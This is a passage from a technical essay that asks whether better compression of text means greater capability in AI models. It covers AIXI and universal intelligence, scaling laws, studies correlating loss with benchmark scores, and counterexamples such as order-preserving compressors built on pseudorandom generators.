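IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score, because it excels in one fairly complex environment and is useless in the others. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher. AIXI gets the highest possible score.

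Legg and Hutter derived Υ from an earlier ranking of agents, which Hutter, who invented AIXI, had constructed to reflect AIXI's equations. Υ may still be a good measure, but AIXI's top score isn't independent evidence that it is.

The measure also scores actions rather than predictions, so a system that only predicts gets no score until someone connects its predictions to actions. One way to do this is to use an environment where each action is a guess at the next bit.

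### Compression supplies one part of three

AIXI consists of a predictor, a reward signal and a search over actions. A better compressor improves only the predictor, which is the sum over programs at the end of the formula.

The playground slide example in *Universal Intelligence* shows how much the search matters. At step k, an agent at the bottom can rest for a reward of 2^(−k−4) or climb for a reward of 0. After climbing, it always slides down at the next step, for a reward of 2^(−k). Over the first two steps, resting twice earns 1/32 + 1/64, or about 0.05, while climbing and sliding earns 0.25. An agent that predicts every consequence perfectly will still rest forever if it looks only one step ahead, but it will climb if it looks two steps ahead.

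Changing the reward has an even bigger effect. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes AIXI's "twin sister", an agent that uses the same predictor but minimizes reward. This agent has the lowest possible intelligence score. The best and worst agents on the scale are therefore equally good at compression.

A defender of the argument could answer that prediction is still the hard part. This is fair for AIXI, but not for agents with limited computers. AIXI's reward is only a number, and unlimited computing power makes its search mechanical, so the predictor contains everything it has to learn about the world. In chess, the rules are short and completely known, so there is hardly anything to learn about how the pieces move. Playing well is still difficult for a limited computer because there are more possible games than atoms in the universe. Hutter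 notes that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial, so a theory that assumes it leaves out this difficulty.

### The version for text

Most people who connect language models with intelligence start from text rather than Turing machines. They argue that text is a product of the world, so predicting it well requires a model of whatever produced it. For example, following a proof helps to predict its last line. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that good prediction means "you understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". People's behavior comes from their thoughts, feelings and ideas, so he expected a model to infer those too.

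An older version of the argument is about conversation. *Universal Intelligence* describes Matt Mahoney's proposal to replace the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in a typed conversation, with a text compression test. A program that compressed dialogue extremely well would be able to predict which replies are likely at every point, so it could also produce a convincing conversation.

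A natural objection is that people wrote the text, so a predictor of it can't become smarter than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, answers with an example about hashes. A hash function turns any text, called the plaintext, into a short string that looks random. Computing the hash takes a fraction of a second, but for a good hash function, the only known way to recover the plaintext is to try plaintexts until one produces the same hash.

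Suppose a web page lists plaintexts paired with their hashes. Each plaintext is 20 random lowercase letters, and each hash is 256 bits long. There are 26²⁰ such plaintexts, about 2 × 10²⁸, so each one carries 94 bits. The table compares two predictors: one that can compute hashes but can't try every plaintext, and one that has unlimited computing power.

| Order on the page | Limited predictor | Unlimited predictor |
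|---|---|---|
| Plaintext, then hash | 94 + 0 = 94 bits | 94 + 0 = 94 bits |
| Hash, then plaintext | 256 + 94 = 350 bits | 94 + 0 = 94 bits |

If the plaintext comes first, both predictors need 94 bits to encode it and none for the hash, which they can compute from the plaintext. If the hash comes first, the limited predictor needs 256 bits for the hash, which looks random to it, and another 94 for the 20 letters, which it still can't predict. The unlimited predictor has already computed the hash of every possible plaintext, so it needs only 94 bits for the hash and none for the letters.

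The person who made the page chose the letters and then computed the hash, so they never had to break the hash function. A perfect predictor of human text would therefore need abilities that no human writer has. The same applies to more ordinary text. A scientific paper reports the results of an experiment, and predicting those results in advance would take more knowledge than writing them down did.

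This is a convincing answer to the claim that human text puts a ceiling on prediction, but it doesn't show that any actual model will learn to break hashes. A model could miss all 256 of those extra bits on every such page and still be excellent at everything else.

Sutskever also argued that a model could use what it has learned about ordinary people to work out what an exceptionally wise and capable person would do, even if no such person exists. This is more speculative. A model trained on human chess games learns which moves people make, including their mistakes. To get better moves, someone has to ask for them in a way that the model can extrapolate to, and a low loss on ordinary games doesn't show that the model has learned enough to do so.

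### Replies to the claim that the ideal is uncomputable

M, AIXI and Υ all depend on sums over every program, so no computer can evaluate them exactly. Solomonoff treated the perfect predictor as a "gold standard" for judging practical methods. The *Treatise* compares this predictor to perfect chess, which nobody can compute either, although Deep Blue approximated it well enough to beat the world champion in 1997.

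There are several computable substitutes. Minimum description length restricts the set of models. Levin complexity adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so programs that run forever drop out:

Kt(x) = min { length(p) + log(time(p)) : U(p) = x }

Hutter constructed AIXItl, a version of AIXI that outperforms any other agent with a program of at most l bits and a computing time of at most t per step, but it needs a computing time of order t · 2^l. For programs of 1,000 bits, 2^l is about 10³⁰¹. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) set out to build a practical test of intelligence because Υ itself is computable only in the limit.

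Solomonoff's ideal is meaningful even though it is uncomputable. But progress towards it is harder to measure than progress in chess, where a better program is one that wins more. The ideal predicts every kind of data well, and a real predictor can get closer to it on one kind without getting closer on another.

### Simplicity and the choice of machine

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence, as the basis for the mathematics. It supports the effort to tie intelligence to decisions in many environments, though.

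Legg and Hutter reply that most people consider the rule rational, and that a measure covering infinitely many environments can't weight them all equally. They admit that the rule can fail, as in their example of a stranger who points to twenty $10 notes in turn and hands over each one if the player answers "yes". By the 13th note, any sensible player will say "yes" again, but the stranger pulls out a gun and shoots. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might have survived. Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence means making the choices most likely to succeed, whether or not they do.

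This is a reasonable defense, but it means the weights in Υ are chosen rather than discovered. They also depend on the machine U, since a program that is short on one machine can be long on another. In prediction, the invariance theorem limits the effect of changing machines to a constant number of bits, but Leike and Hutter show that there is no similar guarantee for agents.

They start with any fixed policy, however foolish, and imagine an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows that policy. Once the agent departs from it, the reward is 0 forever, which they call hell. They then build a new prior that gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture of all environments a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small number such as 0.01.

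As long as the agent follows the policy, both parts of the new prior make identical predictions, so nothing it experiences lowers the probability of hell, which stays at 1/(1 + ε), or about 99%. With rewards scaled between 0 and 1, the agent expects at most 0.0099 from trying anything else, so it keeps to the policy whenever it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. If the task is to guess bits and the policy gets only every third bit right, the agent will follow it forever, even though a coin would be right half the time.

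Yet this "dogmatic" prior compresses almost as well as the ordinary one. It contains the ordinary mixture with a weight of 0.005, so it gives every history at least 0.005 times the probability that the ordinary mixture does. The extra code length is at most −log₂(0.005), or 7.6 bits, over the agent's entire life. An agent may therefore do well with one predictor and worse than a coin flip with another, even though the two predictors differ by fewer than 8 bits in total.

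A predictor of a fixed text sees the next character whatever it predicted, so it can correct its mistakes from the data, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. If it wrongly believes that an action leads to hell, it never takes that action, even though trying it once would be enough to refute the belief.

The usual reply is that such a prior comes from an unnatural machine, designed to cause trouble. The *Treatise* suggests calling a machine natural if a short program can simulate it on an agreed reference machine, but concedes that nobody has agreed on one. Another remedy is to make the agent explore. Leike and Hutter discuss an exploring agent that eventually learns to act well on average, whichever machine defines its prior, but it has to take actions that it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

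Nobody trains language models with a dogmatic prior, so the result doesn't predict how they will behave. But it refutes the general claim that a better compressor must make a better agent, and it does so within the theory people cite to support that claim.

### What a finite predictor learns first

Solomonoff's bound limits the total number of mistakes the predictor makes, but not which ones it makes or when. With unlimited computing power this hardly matters, because M takes every regularity into account from the start. A language model has a limited size and does limited computation per token, so it picks up some regularities long before others and misses many.

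One critic of Yudkowsky's argument imagines a game of rock paper scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a program can win a third of its games by choosing moves at random, so the difficulty of a perfect score doesn't show how much skill an ordinary score requires.

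Supporters can answer that the easy regularities run out. Once a model has learned spelling and grammar, it can shorten its codes further only by learning facts, and after that by learning to reason. This is plausible, and may well be why language models became useful. But it is a claim about real text and real training methods and doesn't follow from the theorem, since the next easiest way for a model to shorten its codes could also be to learn another thousand obscure facts.

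Sutskever was more cautious in a second interview, which Patel published in November 2025 as *Ilya Sutskever*. Sutskever said that pre-training captures "the whole world as projected by people onto text", but that the models of that time generalized dramatically worse than people. He doubted that 100 times more scale would transform everything. A 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of a model's training data and knows much less, yet seems to understand what they do know more deeply.

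That comparison shows how Solomonoff's ideal differs from the loss of a finished model. Solomonoff's bound counts every mistake from the first bit onward, as prequential coding does, so a predictor that needs a huge amount of data to learn a pattern is far from the ideal even if it predicts very well afterwards. Developers usually report the loss at the end of training, which leaves out the mistakes made along the way. A model can therefore reach a record low loss without being any better at learning from a few examples.

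## What scaling laws and benchmarks show about loss and ability

No theorem establishes how much a lower loss improves a real language model's abilities, but researchers can measure it. They compare how well many models predict some text with how those models score on the same tests, and the better predictors score higher on average. This average covers very different models and hides the exceptions, so it is harder to tell which improvements in prediction improve ability.

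### What a scaling law predicts

Training a large model is expensive, so developers want to know in advance how good it will be. They train a series of smaller models, fit a formula to the losses, and use it to estimate the loss of a bigger one. The most common formula, which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues popularized in 2022, is:

L(p, d) = ε + ζ/p^ι + η/d^κ

- L is the loss after training, p is the number of parameters and d is the number of training tokens.
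- ε is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. It stands for whatever is unpredictable in the text.
- ζ/p^ι is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size.
- η/d^κ is the extra loss that comes from the limited amount of data.
- ζ, η, ι and κ are positive constants that researchers estimate from their experiments.

If ι is 0.3, doubling the parameters multiplies the second term by 2^(−0.3), or about 0.81, so that term shrinks by about a fifth. The third term doesn't change, so a developer who only makes the model bigger soon gains very little.

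Training computation is roughly proportional to p times d, so with a fixed budget, 1% more parameters means about 1% less data. The best split is where the effects of these two changes on the loss cancel out, which happens when ι·ζ/p^ι = κ·η/d^κ. If a developer always splits the budget this way, the loss above ε is proportional to c^(−ικ/(ι+κ)), where c is the amount of computation. If ι and κ are both 0.3, this is c^(−0.15), so ten times the computation removes about 29% of the loss above ε. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes this kind of allocation as the core purpose of scaling laws.

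The same shape appears across models from different organizations. *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) measured how well 80 open base models compress text from July 2026, and fitted a version of the formula that uses only model size. In the fit, the compressed text takes up 5.328 + 3.200/P^0.290 percent of its original size, where P is the number of parameters in billions. That gives 8.5% for a model with 1 billion parameters and 7.1% for one with 8 billion. Halving the second term takes about 11 times as many parameters.

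These formulas are less reliable than they look, particularly far from the data. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 to 268 million parameters. They could not see the law when they tried only 4 combinations of training settings at each size, but it became accurate when they tried 256. Even then, their estimates of ε varied greatly from one sample of runs to another.

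More importantly, the formula has no term for any task. It predicts only how many bits a model will need to encode some text. (It also doesn't explain why larger networks predict better, which matters more for interpretability.) Researchers have to test the models to learn how loss relates to ability.

### Thirty-one models and twelve benchmarks

In the best-known test, Huang and colleagues (2024) chose three areas of ability, collected recent text from each, and paired it with benchmarks from the same area.

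| Area | Text to compress | Characters | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and common sense | Web pages, Sept.–Oct. 2023 | 131 million | NaturalQuestions, TriviaQA, ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, MMLU |
| Coding | GitHub code, mainly Python, June–Sept. 2023 | 98 million | HumanEval, MBPP, DS-1000 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics papers, Sept.–Oct. 2023 | 101 million | GSM8K, MATH, SAT-Math, MMLU-Math |

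The study used the newest text available, so that the models were unlikely to have trained on it. It also gave every model the same context of 1,900 tokens, because some models can use much longer contexts than others, which helps them compress long documents but wouldn't help with the short questions in these benchmarks.

Besides the correlations of about −0.95 within each area, Huang and colleagues found one of −0.93 between models' average score on all the benchmarks and their average bits per character on all the text. (At −1, every model would lie exactly on a falling straight line.) A model's average score typically differed from the line by about 3 percentage points. Mixtral and Jamba, which have unusual architectures, also fitted the line well. Even scores on single benchmarks followed it, which surprised the researchers because such scores are usually noisy.

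The strength of the correlation depended on the choice of text. For MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects, the correlation was −0.89 with web pages and −0.93 with textbooks. It was much weaker between mathematics scores and compression of web pages, and between knowledge scores and compression of code. The result is therefore specific to the kind of text, and a model that compresses one kind well tends to be good at tasks involving that kind.

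Two families of models scored better than their compression predicted, probably because of unusual training data. The three Qwen models did so in mathematics, and Huang and colleagues left them out of that fit because the models had probably been trained on some of the test questions. To check this, the researchers looked at the 20% of tokens in each question to which a model gave the lowest probability. If even those probabilities are high, the question was probably in the model's training data. The DeepSeek-Coder models scored better than predicted in coding. The researchers suspected that the developers had trained them on private data resembling the benchmarks, but could not confirm it.

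Besides fine-tuned models, Huang and colleagues excluded weakly trained ones, because a model that is mostly guessing gives noisy scores. That is reasonable, but it removes the stage of training in which the loss falls before the scores start to improve. Also, none of the tasks needed a long context, which an agent needs when it works for hours on a software project.

Tan and colleagues found much the same with newer models and newer text. They compared compression of scientific papers and code with accuracy on MMLU and got a rank correlation of −0.884 (95% confidence interval −0.942 to −0.783). Rank correlation compares only the order of the models, so it doesn't assume a linear relationship.

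They also found that models differ in which kinds of text they compress best. RWKV7-G1J, a model with 13.3 billion parameters, compressed English fiction to 9.30% of its original size, while the much larger Qwen3.5-35B compressed it to 9.73%. Qwen did better on mathematics papers, compressing them to 5.78%, compared with 6.13% for RWKV. After adjusting for each model's overall compression, they found practically no relationship between how well a model compressed news and how well it compressed code.

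### A curve instead of a line

*Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* plots the coding scores of several newer code models against their bits per character and at first finds no clear relationship. This is partly because base models often fail a coding test by leaving a placeholder such as "todo" or writing the code in a form that the test program can't read. On one benchmark, the test program could extract nothing from 136 of StarCoder2-3B's answers.

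The researchers therefore briefly trained each model further on 4,995 examples of properly formatted answers. To change the models as little as possible, they took the examples from sources the models had probably already seen and stopped once nearly all the answers were readable. StarCoder2-3B then gave only one empty answer. They also used a wider set of tests, covering several programming languages and four kinds of task: writing code, repairing it, explaining it and working out what it does.

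With these changes, the logarithm of the score fell almost linearly as bits per character rose (correlation −0.956), so each equal reduction in bits multiplies the score by the same factor. If a reduction of 0.05 bits per character takes a model from 10% to 20%, the next 0.05 would take it to 40%. The researchers think that Huang and colleagues saw only one end of the curve of score against bits per character, where it is nearly straight.

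The typical error was 0.057 for the logarithmic fit and 0.115 for a straight line. These figures aren't quite comparable, because the first is an error in the logarithm of the score and the second is an error in the score itself. The curve also can't continue forever, because no model can score above 100%. But if it holds in the middle range, small improvements in prediction raise scores more for good models than for poor ones, which would make late improvements in loss less likely to be harmless.

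The fit was clearly worse for each task alone than for all four together, and worse for the database language SQL than for Python. One benchmark hardly followed the curve. On it, the OpenCoder model with 1.5 billion parameters beat the one with 8 billion, entirely because of the smaller model's results in C and C++.

### How often single tasks follow the trend

Average scores across tasks can improve smoothly even when scores on individual tasks don't. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and sorted them by how scores changed as the loss fell. Only 18 tasks (39%) improved smoothly enough for a simple formula to fit closely. The formula allowed for curves, so tasks weren't excluded just because their trends weren't straight.

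On some of those 28 tasks, better predictors did worse, or did better up to a point and then worse. On others, scores were very noisy or showed no trend. Some tasks showed breakthroughs, where scores stayed flat over a long range of losses and then rose sharply.

The 39% therefore measures how often ability is easy to predict. It doesn't show that a lower loss is useless in most cases, because scores on a task with a breakthrough do improve once the loss has fallen far enough. Some of the other irregularities depend on the setup. Scores on the CommonsenseQA test rose and fell in the earlier study, but another group's models improved steadily on it. That group's models showed no trend on BoolQ, a reading test, because their losses covered too narrow a range.

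Still, some of the results are a problem for the claim that compression is capability. The researchers compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, on CoQA, a test of conversation. When they measured loss on C4, the RedPajama models reached good scores at a higher loss and so looked better. The order reversed when they measured loss on a collection of computer code. Neither C4 nor the code is the correct text to measure on. So if two models learned from different data, which one has more ability for its level of compression may depend on the text chosen to measure loss.

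### Holding the training data fixed

The picture is much more orderly if all the models learn from the same data. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, set out to find which choices in training affect the link between loss on ordinary text and performance on tasks. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. For each setup, they plotted the checkpoints' loss on ordinary text against their loss on the correct answers to test questions. The points fell close to a curve of this form:

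L(answers) ≈ K · (L(text) − E(text))^m + E(answers)

Each E is the lowest loss the setup could reach on that kind of text, and K and m are constants that set the curve's shape. The researchers then changed one thing, trained new models from scratch, and checked whether these fell on the old curve or a new one.

Changing the training data moved the curve a lot. The curve barely moved when the researchers changed the model's size, context length, learning rate or training schedule, or when they replaced Llama, a Transformer, with Mamba, which processes text very differently. The table compares models of about 420 million parameters after about 8 billion tokens of training. FineWeb-Edu is a selection of educational web pages. The Pile is a mixture of many sources, and the researchers used the uncopyrighted part.

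| Training data | Model | Average loss on five text collections | Average loss on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |

The two Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 compress equally well on average, but the FineWeb-Edu model is much better at predicting correct answers. Most of this gap comes from a single benchmark, MMLU, where the FineWeb-Edu model has a loss of 2.24 and the C4 model has a loss of 5.33. Educational web pages presumably contain more text that resembles exam questions. The Pile models compress best of all but predict the correct answers less well than the FineWeb-Edu models.

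These experiments have an important weakness, because loss on the correct answer isn't the same as accuracy. A model can give the right answer a higher probability than before and still give a wrong answer an even higher one. One of the Mamba models never did better than chance on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, even though its loss on the right answers followed the curve.

Lourie and colleagues (2026) provide some of the missing evidence. They tested the perplexity–capability correspondence, the idea that models trained on the same data have the same abilities if they have the same loss (perplexity is another way of stating loss). They compared two versions of the Transformer that differ in where the network rescales its internal values. When they plotted accuracy on several easy tasks against loss, both versions fell on one trend.

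They then use the correspondence to reduce the compute that research requires. If it holds, someone comparing two architectures can check which one reaches a given loss with less compute, without measuring abilities that small models barely have. In their test, the version that developers now prefer performed better in models of at most 134 million parameters, although the field had originally taken nearly three years to settle on it. The researchers stress that the method works only for changes to the model, because changing the data breaks the correspondence.

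This doesn't contradict the 2025 finding by Lourie and colleagues that most tasks are hard to predict. Suppose scores on a task stay flat until the loss falls to 2.5 and then jump. Nobody could have used the losses of smaller models to predict the jump, but the scores of two different architectures could still both jump at 2.5.

### Exceptions with the same data

Training models on the same data doesn't guarantee that the ones that compress text better will score higher on benchmarks. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) studied 85 versions of a 24-layer network that saw the same documents in the same order but used different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. For four benchmarks, it compared each version's scores with how well that version compressed the benchmark text, including the reference answers. The correlations ranged from +0.02 to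 −0.30, so the better compressors were barely better at the tasks.

Part of the reason is that a model can save bits on an answer without getting better at choosing it. Take a question about which piece of safety equipment keeps mold spores out of the lungs, where the options are safety goggles, a breathing mask, rubber gloves and a lead apron. The bits for the correct answer split into two parts:

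−log₂ p(correct answer) = −log₂ p(any of the options) − log₂ p(correct answer, given one of the options)

Say that one model gives the four options a combined probability of 1/16, and half of that goes to the breathing mask. It needs 4 + 1 = 5 bits. Another model gives the options a combined probability of 1/4 and again puts half on the mask, so it needs 2 + 1 = 3 bits. The second model is the better compressor, but a multiple-choice test would find no difference, because the test only compares the options with one another. Schaeffer and Koyejo found that a change of tokenizer mostly affects the first part. (If an option can be written as tokens in more than one way, there is also a third part for the spelling.)

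Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that tokenizers hardly matter, but their curves cover models from the start of training to the end, and a small shift is easy to overlook on that scale. The 85 networks were about equally good. Their scores varied only 1.2 to 2.4 times as much as scores from repeated runs, so noise probably hides part of any real relationship. But noise can't be the whole explanation, because the least noisy benchmark had the weakest correlation.

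The training setting that produces the best predictor doesn't always produce the best starting point for later training. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) examines weight decay, which pulls a network's parameters towards zero during training. A model with 1 billion parameters reached its lowest loss, 2.6088, with weight decay at 0.1. Losses were higher at 0.3 and 1.0 (2.6208 and 2.7064), but those two models did noticeably better after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks.

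These may well be exceptions to a sound general rule. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes models of 10 sizes that learned from records of human games and then had to solve puzzles. Among models of the same size, those with more pretraining stayed ahead after fine-tuning, across a thousandfold range of computation.

A more serious exception comes from chemistry. Sagawa and Kojima (2026), in *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, trained networks to fill in hidden symbols in written descriptions of molecules, then used them to predict 36 properties, such as whether a molecule acts against HIV. In one experiment, they followed a single network through training with the data fixed, and its loss kept falling. When they froze the network and trained only a simple final layer on top of it, predictions of 26 of the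 36 properties tended to get worse as the loss fell. When they retrained the whole network for each property, performance levelled off early.

Filling in a molecule's symbols may have little to do with how the molecule behaves in the body. Web text, by contrast, contains questions and answers, worked problems and a great deal of code, so learning to predict it already includes learning the tasks in the benchmarks. That would explain why loss is such a good guide to ability in language models, and why its value as a guide depends so much on the data.

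### Frontier models in 2026

Most of this research uses small or open models. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of 13 of the company's own base models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra. All were measured on the same set of code from OpenAI's codebase, which the company had kept out of training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes these results as evidence that pre-training is still producing gains.

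Pretraining loss has been falling faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has since fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with the company's own loss curve, which also falls. He writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss is good for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. Pachocki had gone further and suggested that AI companies use loss, along with other measurements, to set limits they wouldn't cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan sees drawbacks in basing such limits on loss, partly because it doesn't measure what reinforcement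 learning adds.

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives an example of that gap. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

The frontier data make it very hard to argue that the link between loss and ability disappears in the largest models. Lorica notes that models have improved at reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity as losses have fallen. But 13 models from one company, tested on that company's code, can't show what caused the improvement. Over those four years the developers presumably changed the models' size, data, architecture and post-training, often all at once.

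### Whether a lower loss causes the gain

The same difficulty affects every comparison across finished models. A company with more money can train a bigger model on better data and also hire skilled people to prepare it for tests. Its model will have a lower loss and higher scores, so the two will be correlated across models even if some of what lowered the loss did nothing for the scores.

Nobody can change a model's loss directly. A researcher changes the architecture or the data, and then both the loss and the abilities may respond. Suppose someone adds a table of common software licenses to a language model. Many code files begin with a license, so the model would compress GitHub better, but it wouldn't write better programs. Its bits per character would then predict too high a score. One such change wouldn't noticeably weaken a correlation across 31 models, because the differences between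 a small model and a large one are so much bigger. (Theorists have built more extreme counterexamples.)

A project to design a network that is easier to understand might improve the loss by a small amount, and the correlation across models is a poor guide to how a change that small affects ability. In the data from Huang and colleagues, scores were typically 3 points off the fitted line, which could easily be more than the project's whole effect on the score.

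The experiments with fixed data are better evidence because the researchers chose what to change and retrained the models. They suggest that ordinary improvements to architectures and optimizers raise ability along with compression. If the new network reaches a lower loss than current ones for the same money, other developers can use it to build more capable models, whatever its inventor intended. If it only matches their loss at the same cost, it should have about the same abilities, so it could improve understanding without increasing capability. The fixed-data result therefore counts against the hope that a better predictor will be no more capable, but it doesn't rule out a predictor that is equally good and easier to understand.

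Architecture may also change how loss relates to ability. Mayilvahanan and colleagues point to earlier work in which a model built up gradually from the layers of a smaller one had a markedly different relationship between loss and accuracy. Some models that used the same parameters to read tokens in and to predict them also deviated from the usual curves, though nobody has shown that the sharing was the reason. These are only leads, but they are enough to show that the fixed-data rule isn't universal.

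Changing the training data offers more room to shape a model's abilities, because it can alter which ones come with a given loss. So far, developers have mostly used this to make models more capable. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined public training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years. They compared the resulting models by benchmark scores, because models trained on different data can't be fairly compared by loss. They found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes had made it 3.7 times as efficient. The experiments were small and the benchmarks fairly easy, so the exact figures may not hold for frontier models. But if they are roughly right, most of the progress in pretraining came from changes in data, where loss is the least reliable guide to ability.

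## Cases where compression and capability come apart

Models that compress text better are usually more capable, but a correlation across ordinary training runs can't show whether the two ever diverge. They do in several cases, which refute different versions of the claim that better compression means greater capability. Each case has a reply, usually that the compressor was given the wrong test or the wrong amount of computing power. Some of these replies successfully defend the claim, but others defend it only by removing its content.

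### A perfect compressor that cannot predict

Arithmetic coding turns any predictor into a compressor. Mazor and colleagues proved that compressors that preserve alphabetical order can also be turned into predictors. With these compressors, if one text comes before another alphabetically, its compressed version does too. Arithmetic coding has this property because it arranges the intervals for all possible texts alphabetically from 0 to 1.

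Feeding coin flips to the decompressor turns an order-preserving compressor into a predictor. If a text compresses to 10 bits, the flips have a 1 in 1,024 chance of starting with those bits, so the decompressor produces the text with at least that probability. In general, it produces a text that compresses to L bits with a probability of at least 2^(−L). A predictor that uses these probabilities needs at most L bits for the text, no more than the compressor does. Arithmetic coding does the reverse, turning a predictor into an order-preserving compressor, and adds at most 2 bits per text. Predictors and order-preserving compressors are therefore equivalent to within 2 bits per text.

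The order matters because the predictor has to compute these probabilities in a reasonable time. To predict what follows "the cat", it needs the share of random strings that decompress to texts beginning "the cat s", the share that decompress to texts beginning "the cat r", and so on. Texts with the same opening are next to each other in alphabetical order, so if the compressor preserves that order, the strings that produce them form one unbroken block. The predictor can find both ends by repeated halving, as a person finds a name in a phone book. If the compressor scrambles the order, those strings may be scattered, and the predictor might have to try every string.

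Mazor and colleagues' counterexample uses a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient program can distinguish from random bits. Suppose the seed x has 1,000 bits and the generator's output g(x) has 2,000. Each file is 3,000 bits long and consists of g(x) followed by x. The compressor keeps only the seed, and the decompressor runs the generator on it to restore the first 2,000 bits. No scheme can do better, because there are 2^1000 equally likely files and telling them apart takes 1,000 bits.

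A predictor reads the file from left to right, so it meets g(x) first. To any efficient program those 2,000 bits look like coin flips and cost about 1 bit each. A predictor that did much better could serve as a test for telling the generator's output from real randomness, and no efficient test can do that. The predictor therefore needs nearly 2,000 bits at the very least, about twice as many as the compressor. With longer seeds the gap grows in proportion. (Yudkowsky's page of hashes relied on the same asymmetry: the order that put the hash first was the expensive one.)

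The result assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, and a proof would also show that P is not equal to NP, but modern cryptography depends on the assumption. Mazor and colleagues show that the assumption is necessary for the result. If one-way functions don't exist, then for any data that a program can generate efficiently, a good compressor of any kind yields a predictor that is almost as good.

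So a good compressor need not contain a good predictor. Given random bits, the decompressor in the example will write perfect new files of the same kind, but nobody can use it to continue a file that someone else has started, which is what people routinely ask language models to do.

The claim that compression is capability holds for language models, because they are predictors and compress by arithmetic coding. Limiting the claim to order-preserving compression adds a condition that is precise and easy to check, but the claim then means the same as "prediction is capability". A predictor with unlimited computing power would also close the gap by trying every seed, but no such machine can exist, and the claim was supposed to be about real ones.

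The theorem also helps to explain why Delétang and colleagues got poor results when they built predictors out of ordinary compressors. Their method checked how much longer the compressed text became with each possible next symbol. Mazor and colleagues point out that compressed lengths are whole numbers of bits, so this method can only weight the options by powers of 2. If the true probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, the method makes a small error at every symbol, and the errors add up over the whole text.

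### Bits of unequal value

The second case, which needs no cryptography, is a model that predicts software fault reports. Each report is 1,000 tokens long, and one token near the end names the file that caused the fault. The model gives the correct name a probability of 1/100. One research team improves the model so that it works out the cause and gives the name a probability of 1. This saves log₂(100), or 6.64 bits, per report, which is 0.0066 bits per token. Another team teaches the original model a formatting pattern, such as how lines are indented, and saves 0.01 bits per token, or 10 bits per report. The second team's change saves more bits, but its model still gives the correct file name a probability of 1/100.

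The second team has built the better compressor, but only the first team's model can find the fault. In this example, predicting one decisive token better improves compression as much as predicting 660 formatting tokens better. If the reports had two decisive tokens, the first model would also compress better, so the compression ranking depends on how often decisive tokens occur. The example shows that the better compressor of two isn't always the more capable model, but it doesn't show how often real models differ in this way.

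Long documents provide some evidence that better compression does not always mean greater capability. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025), loss on short texts is a good guide to performance on short tasks, but several groups have found that loss on long texts fails to track how well models understand them. In *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-Context Language Modeling?*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) attribute this to averaging the loss over all tokens. Most tokens in a long document are easy to predict from the last few sentences, so the average mostly reflects those tokens rather than the few that depend on something many pages back.

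Fang and colleagues identify these key tokens by comparing a model's predictions given the long context with its predictions given only a short one. They then compute the loss on the key tokens alone. They report that this measure had a correlation of up to −0.96 with scores on long-context benchmarks, far stronger than that of ordinary loss. They also gave the key tokens extra weight during fine-tuning, which improved the models on a range of benchmarks. Helm, Daheim and Gurevych (2025), in *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling*, suspect that models struggle with long texts partly because of the usual practice of weighting every token equally.

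Defenders of the claim can therefore say that compression is capability as long as one counts the right bits. The strength of this defense depends on how they choose those bits. Fang and colleagues' rule uses only the model's predictions, not the benchmark answers, so it could have failed, and its success is some evidence for the claim. But the rule failed in a different setting. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) tried two versions of it on different styles of written-out reasoning and got rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.62, compared with 0.82 for plain loss, probably because the reasoning was too short for distant context to matter.

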